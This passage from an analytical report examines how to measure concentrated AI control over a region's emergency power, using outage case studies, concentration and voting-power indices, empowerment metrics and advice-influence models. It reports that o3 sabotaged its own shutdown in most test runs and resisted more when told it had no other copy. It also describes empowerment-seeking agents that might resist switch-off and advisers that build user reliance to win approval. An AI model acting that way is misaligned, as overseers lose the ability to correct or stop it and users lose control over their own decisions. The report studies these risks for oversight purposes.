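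Customers who used the models through Amazon's cloud also lost access in every region, though Amazon told them they could keep using Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8 (IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026)). Developers went back to Opus or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which The Next Web considered a significant step down for heavy coding work. Some tried Chinese models. The coding company Kilo reported that one of them, MiniMax M3, became the third most popular model among its users on OpenRouter, which offers many models. Kilo sells access to M3, and its ranking doesn't show how many of those users had been using Fable.

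The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day outage. Some American organisations got Mythos back earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The length of the outage depended on Anthropic's talks with the government, so it doesn't measure how quickly users adapted. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that the company had to reassure officials that it could stop people getting around its safeguards.

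Substitution time was probably a few minutes for someone who used Fable in a chat window and could choose Opus 4.8 instead. A company that had to test another model first may have needed hours or days. Nobody seems to have measured either time. Anthropic describes Mythos as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If that is right, its partners had no full substitute for at least two weeks, although they had managed without Mythos until 9 June.

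This case supports only limited conclusions, mainly because few companies could have rebuilt an important service around Fable in three days. The Next Web describes many of the affected developers as still evaluating it for real products. Users could also postpone work until it came back. InfoQ (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Fable to return "as soon as possible".

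Demand for Fable stayed modest after its return. Gizmodo reports that it made up only 11% of businesses' spending on Anthropic, based on billing data from the finance company Ramp. Opus 4.8 made up 28% in July, according to figures that Willison reproduced. Fable's small share could mean that few businesses needed it, that few wanted to pay its high price, or that the shutdown had made some of them wary.

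There is little public evidence of losses. Ashish Tandon, head of the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that the shutdown was "an operational shock, not a policy abstraction" for Indian companies, but none of the executives in the article quantified the damage or described a particular service that failed. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose revenue because of the Pentagon's ban and that export restrictions could happen again, but Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no amounts. In its lawsuit over the ban, the company put its own lost business at billions of dollars, but that figure doesn't measure the harm to users.

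IsDown's log shows that errors increased on Opus 4.8, the obvious fallback, about an hour after Anthropic's notice. Many users switching from Fable at once could have caused this, but the log includes no cause and lists errors on Claude models nearly every day that week. This possibility still matters for backup planning, because a fallback that works for one customer may fail when everyone needs it at once.

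### Why neither case resembles the region

In both cases, people used a supplier's model but still made the final decisions. An analyst who loses Claude works more slowly but can still read a satellite image and write a brief. By contrast, if the region's dispatch agents stop, nobody allocates the power until the engineers take over. The Pentagon also kept Maven, which had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Losing the whole platform would have been a much harder test than changing one of its models.

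The Pentagon had relied on Claude for a long time but had months to replace it. Fable's users had only hours, but they had barely begun to rely on it. A failure of the region's agents would combine long dependence with a sudden loss, which neither event did, and the hospitals could wait only 8 hours.

The June order supports the view that governments hold the real control over AI models, since one letter was enough to shut off two of them worldwide. But the government could give that order easily because nearly everyone had another model to use. The decision would have been much harder if hospitals had depended on Fable for their electricity.

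### Switching a system off on purpose

After the June shutdown, the research firm Gartner advised companies to decide which other models would be acceptable for each kind of work, and to pause work that could not tolerate a weaker one. This is sensible for an office, but a power grid cannot pause, so its operators need to know beforehand whether the fallback works. They could learn much more from a planned exercise than from either event in 2026.

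Suppose an intelligence agency has 20 similar teams of analysts and cuts off the AI model for ten of them, chosen at random and without warning. The teams that keep it need two hours to prepare a brief. The others need five hours on the first day and three by the end of the week. If three hours is acceptable, the substitution time is about a week. A war or a better rival product would affect both groups, so this comparison makes it easier than in the Pentagon's case to separate the effect of losing the model from other causes. The agency would have to set firm deadlines for the briefs, because otherwise the teams could put off their work until the model returned, as Fable's users could.

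Netflix has long run exercises like this with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to fix whatever breaks. The engineers therefore have a strong reason to build services that survive the loss of any one server. But the servers are largely interchangeable, so the exercise is more like losing one agent from a large fleet than losing the system that makes the decisions.

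Aviation is a closer precedent. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration warned that constant use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly from a dangerous situation, and it encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. On these flights the pilot takes over from the automatic system and can usually hand control back within seconds if something goes wrong.

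The region could start with an even safer exercise. Engineers would decide where the power should go without seeing the agents' choices, while the agents continued to run the supply. This would put no patient at risk, even on a cold night. Comparing the two sets of decisions would show how quickly and how well the engineers could ration power, but not whether they could operate the controls.

For that, the engineers would have to disconnect an agent. The region could do without agent A in mild weather, but it could not safely disconnect A, B and D together, as a fault in their shared model might. Such tests can be dangerous. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of how the plant would cope with a loss of power. The engineers could take control of each agent's units before disconnecting it, but they would then be practising an orderly handover. To practise a sudden loss of all three,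 they would need a simulator, whose results would be only as good as its designers' understanding of the grid.

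## Measuring influence and concentration

Drills can show how long people would need to replace an agent. Measuring how concentrated control is also requires counting the agents and working out how much each of them decides. Both are harder than they sound. For example, four dispatch agents share control of the region's emergency power, but they run on only two base models, and the number of owners may differ from both counts.

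### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of counting AIs with a story set in 2030. Someone lets a Claude agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, and works with a cluster of small Qwen models and the household's Alexa. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then, the Qwen models that took part no longer exist. The first Claude and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

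Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to counting agents. Agents work in swarms, and they cooperate with agents that run on other companies' models. An agent's model, instructions and memory can all change until nothing of the original remains. Some agents exist for minutes and others for years. A copy may include only the trained model, or also the instructions and the whole conversation so far. Observers can't read an agent's goals directly and have to infer them from its behaviour.

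Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalise AI systems as well as their owners, so they group systems by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to treat the pair as one.

It is uncertain whether copies of a model are like the second pair. In early tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the warning that they would never run again might have been enough to cause the increase.

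Shared goals matter if agents might work together against people. Most of the dangers in the region don't require any goals, so it is more useful there to count agents as one if a single cause could stop or misdirect them all at the same time. The count then depends on the cause. A broken network cable might stop only agent D. A bad update to the model that A, B and D share could disable all three, and so could a government order like the one that shut off two Claude models in June 2026. If one company owned A and C, it could order both to withhold power, even though they run on different models.

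### Shares of control

Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the holders' percentage shares. It is close to zero if there are very many small holders and 10,000 if there is only one. Squaring gives large holders more weight.

| How to count | Shares of the 120 units | Squares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
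| By agent | 37.5%, 25%, 20.8%, 16.7% | 1,406 + 625 + 434 + 278 | 2,743 |
| By base model | 79.2%, 20.8% | 6,267 + 434 | 6,701 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same value. The region has the equivalent of 3.6 equal holders when shares are grouped by agent and 1.5 when they are grouped by base model.

Counting by agent is right for faults and attacks that affect one agent at a time, such as a stolen password that opens only agent B. Counting by base model is right when the model has a flaw, gets a bad update or is withdrawn by its developer. Counting by owner is right for commands and contract disputes. If one company owned A and C, the index by owner would be about 4,306.

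Averaging these figures would make little sense because they describe different events. If only a tenth of the agents' failures come from the shared model, most incidents will involve a single agent, and the lower index describes those incidents well. The higher index describes the rare incidents that leave the region with 25 units.

The index also depends on which total is used to calculate the shares. If the 120 units were only a tenth of the region's power and human dispatchers controlled the rest, the index among the agents would still be 2,743, although AI would control far less of the region's power. Anyone who publishes the index should therefore also publish the total share of the resource that AI controls.

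### Why share is not power

The residual supply index tests whether the region can meet its demand without one agent if all the others are working. The Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to study voting, considers every possible combination of agents instead. It treats the region as a weighted voting game, in which each agent's weight is its units of power and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches the region's demand. An agent is critical to a coalition that meets demand with it but not without it. An agent's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all agents.

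With demand at 100, the only coalitions with enough power are A, B and C together and all four agents. A, B and C are critical in both coalitions, and D is critical in neither.

| Agent | Share of units | Banzhaf index, demand 100 | Banzhaf index, demand 90 | Banzhaf index, demand 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 33.3% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 33.3% | 20% | 16.7% |
| C | 20.8% | 33.3% | 20% | 16.7% |
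| D | 16.7% | 0% | 20% | 16.7% |

A holds almost twice as many units as C, but when demand is 100 they have equal power because the region cannot meet demand without either of them. When demand is 90, A and any two of the others can meet it, so D becomes as powerful as B, even though B holds 50% more units.

This matters because demand forecasts can easily be wrong by 10%. A regulator who expected a demand of 100 and inspected only the agents with any Banzhaf power would ignore D. If demand turned out to be 90 and B failed, D would be essential, since A and C have only 70 units between them. The change is even larger when agents are grouped by base model. At 100, the shared model and C's model each have half of the Banzhaf power. At 90, the shared model can meet demand alone, so it has all of it. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is 6,701 at both levels of demand.

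*Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (2012) cites a result that the effect of changing the quota is bounded for a given set of players. But with only four agents, the bound still allows D's share of power to rise from zero to a fifth.

D's score of zero can also mislead. At a demand of 100, the region is already 10 units short once B fails. Losing D as well increases the shortage to 30 units, but this doesn't raise D's score because the Banzhaf index counts only whether there is a shortage, not how large it is.

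The index assumes that all coalitions are equally likely, as *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) explains. This is like tossing a coin to decide whether each agent takes part. The assumption is reasonable if the agents' owners are in a dispute and nobody knows who will side with whom, but it poorly describes machines that nearly always work.

Suppose each agent works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. At a demand of 100, A is critical whenever B and C are both working, which is 98% of the time. At a demand of 60, A is critical only if one or two of the other agents have failed, which is about 3% of the time. Under the coin-toss assumption, these figures are 25% and 75%, which wrongly makes A critical more often at the lower demand. The residual supply index is more realistic here.

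The coin-toss assumption can also greatly exaggerate the power of one large holder. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that the ratio of a big player's Banzhaf power to its share has no upper limit. Suppose one agent controls 30 units, 70 others control one unit each, and demand is 51. The large agent has 30% of the units but about 99% of the Banzhaf power, because a random half of the small agents would supply only about 35 units. If the small agents nearly always work, however, they supply about 69 units and hardly ever need the large one.

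Another standard measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, treats every order in which agents could join a coalition as equally likely. At a demand of 90, it gives A half of the power and the other three agents a sixth each, compared with 40% and 20% under the Banzhaf index. Neither index gives the true figure, so whether A broke a rule limiting any agent to 45% of the power would depend on which index the drafters had chosen.

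### Measuring decisions

Both indices start from the amount of power each agent controls. But an agent that controls few units might make thousands of decisions a day that nobody reviews. Shu and Wei, who also modelled how work collects in a few systems, propose a measure for this called control mass:

control mass = λ × ι × ρ × φ

Here λ is how many decisions a person or system makes in a given time, and ι is the average impact of those decisions. The reach, ρ, is the number of places or processes in which each decision takes effect. The last factor, φ, is the fraction of decisions that can take effect without anyone else substantively reversing them. In Shu and Wei's model, whoever has the largest control mass, human or AI, has effective control.

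Suppose agent A makes 1,000 decisions a day. Each moves 2 units of power on average and takes effect at 3 substations, and 90% of the decisions stand. Its control mass is 1,000 × 2 × 3 × 0.9, or 5,400. The chief engineer makes 10 decisions a day. Each moves 40 units at one substation, and all of them stand. The engineer's control mass is 400, so the agent appears to be in charge.

However, the formula doesn't specify a unit for impact. If impact is measured in lives at risk, an average decision might score 0.001 for the agent and 5 for the engineer. The agent's control mass is then 2.7 and the engineer's is 50, so the engineer is in charge. Both calculations follow the formula, which gives no basis for choosing between the units.

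Multiplying uncertain estimates also makes the result much less certain. If each of the four estimates could be twice the true value, the product could be 16 times too large. The agent's 5,400 could really be about 338, less than the engineer's 400. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by shifting each estimate slightly.

A more basic fault is that the formula multiplies averages. Suppose an agent makes 990 reversible decisions that move 1 unit each and 10 irreversible decisions that move 100 units each. The average impact is 1.99 units and φ is 1%. With a reach of one, the control mass is 1,000 × 1.99 × 0.01, or about 20. But the irreversible decisions move 1,000 units in total, so the formula understates their impact by a factor of 50. Adding up the impact of each irreversible decision would avoid this.

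Shu and Wei accept that control mass does not measure a physical quantity, and they compare it with ideas like market power. They leave calibrating their model and estimating thresholds to later studies of particular industries. For now, the separate factors are more useful than their product. A utility could report that an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and that staff reverse 4 of them, without claiming that these numbers can be combined to measure total control.

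### Measuring what someone could do

Control mass describes decisions that an agent actually makes. An agent might be able to cut off a hospital but never do so, and a record of its past decisions wouldn't reveal that power. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, includes options the agent doesn't use. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to own even if they have no bottle to open.

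The formula for a single action is

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the action and S is what the agent can sense of the world afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, which is how much S reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent that can send spare power to any one of eight districts has log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

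The measure doesn't depend on the agent's goals, which is convenient because goals are hard to observe. But it doesn't reflect how much the results matter, so an agent that can choose between eight colours for a warning light also has 3 bits.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly this can go wrong when the measure is used for people. In their example, a person has three moves and might have any one of four goals. A robot decides what the person's controls do:

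- They can work a board of seven switches that has nothing to do with the goals. With each move, the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 options. Three moves allow 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, different sequences, so empowerment is 9 bits.
- They can work the goals themselves. The person can reach any of the four goals on any of the three moves, or reach none. That makes 13 possible results, so empowerment is about 3.7 bits.

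A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the board, where the person can't achieve anything they want.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that starts from goals instead. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate C_g, roughly the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a reduction for delay. The person's power is

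I = log₂ Σ (C_g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. They suggest 2. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits. In the example with the switches, the person has 2 bits if the controls work the goals. The board gives no chance of achieving any of the four goals, so its score is minus infinity.

Suppose a region's coordinator might want emergency electricity to go first to the hospital, the waterworks, the telephone exchange or a shelter. If the coordinator can guarantee whichever one they choose, their power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If an agent takes over and grants each request only half of the time, each term is 0.5², or 0.25. The four terms add up to 1, so the coordinator's power falls to log₂ 1, or 0 bits. The score would be the same if the electricity always went first to the hospital, whatever the coordinator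 wanted.

With ζ equal to 1, the coordinator would still have 1 bit. Raising the exponent therefore gives reliable choices more weight relative to uncertain ones. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) wanted a choice between two certain outcomes to count as more power than a choice between two coin tosses. With an exponent of 2, the first is worth 1 bit and the second 0.

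Combining the scores of many people requires further value judgments. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives the most weight to people with little power. With one plausible setting, a group of three people with 2 bits each gets a combined score of 0.4, while a group of one person with 0 bits and two with 10 bits each gets about 0. Readers will disagree about this ranking, and data cannot settle the disagreement.

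The larger practical difficulty is that the measure needs a model of how the world works, a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them. Nobody has such a model for a whole region. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that errors in the model could lead to "wishful thinking", in which an AI system overestimates people's power.

They also designed the measure mainly as a goal for AI systems, and using it that way could make concentrated control worse. In their analysis, a robot with this goal would usually let people pause it, unless they relied on it too much, and would probably prevent them from destroying it. If the region's agents had this goal, they might resist being switched off because the hospitals depended on them.

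Researchers have begun to estimate such quantities from records instead of complete models of the world, as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does for language-model agents. The paper's estimate averages over the situations an agent meets during its normal behavior, so it may miss options that the agent has but never uses, which are the main reason to measure empowerment.

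To measure people's control, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often users achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. If coordinators got the result they wanted 90% of the time last year and 40% this year, and chance alone would give 25%, they have lost most of their control. This requires a record of what the coordinators wanted. They might also stop asking for things that the agent always refuses, which would raise their success rate while their real control fell.

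### Influence through advice

An agent that only gives advice has no decision authority, but it may have a lot of influence. The largest study of this so far, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its researchers work at Anthropic. A small AI model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that Claude could distort the user's beliefs, that the user was leaving moral judgments to Claude, and that the user was leaving personal decisions or actions to it.

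The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted in a way that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a message that Claude had written and then told it, "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because the researchers could look at only one conversation at a time, and people who regret something later may never mention it to Claude. The ratings were also imperfect, although more than 95% were within one level of a human's.

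The figures describe one company's chatbot, and few of these conversations probably involved a scarce resource, so the method is more relevant to the region than the numbers. A utility could apply similar ratings to its control-room records to look for staff who had stopped questioning the agents.

The study also shows that approval is a poor guide to who is in control, because people can be satisfied with a conversation when they don't know that anything has gone wrong. The researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe risks, and for those in which users had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

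The rate at which professionals approve an agent's recommendations has a similar problem, because it doesn't show who makes the decisions. Suppose control-room staff approve 98 of every 100 recommendations from agent A. They might study every recommendation and reject the two bad ones, in which case the staff make the decisions. Or they might approve almost everything unread and reject two at random, in which case the agent does.

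Two tests could distinguish these cases. In a simulator, trainers could add 20 recommendations that are clearly wrong. Staff are reviewing the advice if they reject 18 of these, but not if they reject only 3. The utility could also ask staff to record their own choice before they see the agent's. If they disagree with the agent in 30 of 100 cases and then switch to its choice in 24 of those, the agent determines the outcome in 80% of disagreements. This may be good if the agent is usually right, so the utility should also record which choice turned out better.

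A single test could soon be out of date, because advice can increase people's reliance on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models influence as ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each exchange:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

The number η is how much a message increases reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε starts at 10%, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, then ε reaches 63% after ten exchanges and levels off at 83%. A regulator who measured the agent's influence on the first day would find it small. Reliance can grow over many exchanges even though the person is free to ignore the advice in each one.

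Oberman also shows that an adviser rewarded for approval in each exchange may benefit from making people more reliant. In one example, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance if a session lasts 16 rounds, but not if it lasts 15. An outside limit on influence would restrict the damage, and erasing the adviser's memory often enough would remove the incentive. The model is deliberately simple and has not been fitted to real users. It also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, so it may count some helpful advice as a loss of control.

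The evidence that ordinary training produces such advisers is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score responses during training. The paper's 360 prompts were designed to draw out responses that weaken people's control, and choosing the responses the model scored highest made such responses neither much more nor much less common.

### Getting the data

Outsiders could calculate very few of these measures today, because the necessary information belongs to different organisations or does not exist.

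| Measure | Information it requires | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration by agent | How much power each agent controls | Utilities |
| Concentration by base model | Which model each agent runs on | Suppliers |
| Banzhaf index | Each agent's power, and demand at the time | Utilities and the grid operator |
| Control mass | Every decision, its effects and any reversal | Partly utilities and suppliers |
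| Human power | What people might want and could achieve | Nobody |
| Influence of advice | People's choices before and after the advice | Nobody, unless someone runs a test |

Even a company studying its own data faces limits. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated to study changes over the past year. Moderate and severe risks became more common in these conversations, but people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the mix of raters may have changed. For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation separately instead of following individual users, which would have been the best way to see reliance grow.

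A regulator would need much less data on individuals. To measure concentration by base model, it would need a list of agents, the power each one controls and the model each one runs on. Both suppliers and utilities would have to report.

### How companies could game the measures

Once a measure has legal consequences, companies have a reason to improve the score without changing anything else. The easiest way is to divide an agent. If A's owner replaced it with three identical agents that controlled 15 units each, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by agent would fall from 2,743 to 1,806, even though the same owner and model would still control all 45 units. Arbel and colleagues point out that companies already use layers of subsidiaries to hide who is responsible, and that copying an AI system is far easier than creating another company.

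Counting by base model would prevent this trick, but it would encourage a supplier to adjust the shared model slightly for each customer and call the results three different models. The index by base model would then fall from 6,701 to 2,743, although the three versions might still share almost all their faults. Regulators could test for this by giving the versions the same difficult cases and checking how often they make the same mistakes.

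The Banzhaf index also has loopholes. With demand at 100, suppose A's owner takes over D. The owner's share of the electricity rises from 37.5% to 54%, but its Banzhaf index stays at one third because D's index was zero. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) proves that taking over a player with a Banzhaf index of zero never changes the buyer's index. If demand were 90, the combined agent's index would be 60%. A company could therefore seek approval for the takeover using figures from the colder night, when demand is 100.

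Splitting an agent has less predictable effects on the Banzhaf index. Splitting it in two can at most double its power, but *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* shows that splitting it into more parts can reduce its power by an arbitrarily large factor. A company could look for such a split to appear less powerful.

Companies can also make human control look stronger than it is. If a law limited the number of decisions an agent could make without approval, a utility could ask an employee to click "approve" 1,000 times a day. On paper, the agent would make no decisions without approval. Planting errors among the decisions would expose this, as long as the employee didn't know when to expect them.

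Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, so investigators could trace the action to the company's owners. This would make owners easier to count and make it harder for them to hide behind extra agents. It would not show that several A-corps relied on the same base model unless the register also recorded which model each one used.

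### The missing threshold

No one has shown that any of these numbers predicts the probability of a catastrophe. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a Herfindahl–Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the region is above that level by either count. But that threshold is meant for judging competition, not the risk of deaths. If the hospitals bought enough fuel for 13 hours, they would be much safer, and the index would not change.

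Experience is unlikely to provide a threshold soon. If 50 regions used similar agents for ten years without a disaster, those 500 region-years would still be consistent with a chance of disaster of up to about 0.6% a year in each region. If the true chance were 0.1% a year, the probability of seeing no disaster in that time would be 61%. Finding out whether the chance is higher in regions with an index of 6,000 than in those with 2,000 would take far more data, and the agents would have changed many times before anyone collected it.

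Smaller incidents are common enough to study. Researchers could check whether regions with a higher index by base model have larger shortages, or whether staff who miss more planted errors also miss more real ones. This would show which measures are worth keeping, though those measures may not predict the largest disasters, which may have different causes.

Regulators can set some limits without knowing these probabilities. Grid engineers design networks to survive the loss of any one major component, however unlikely that loss is. The region would fail this standard if the shared base model were counted as a component.
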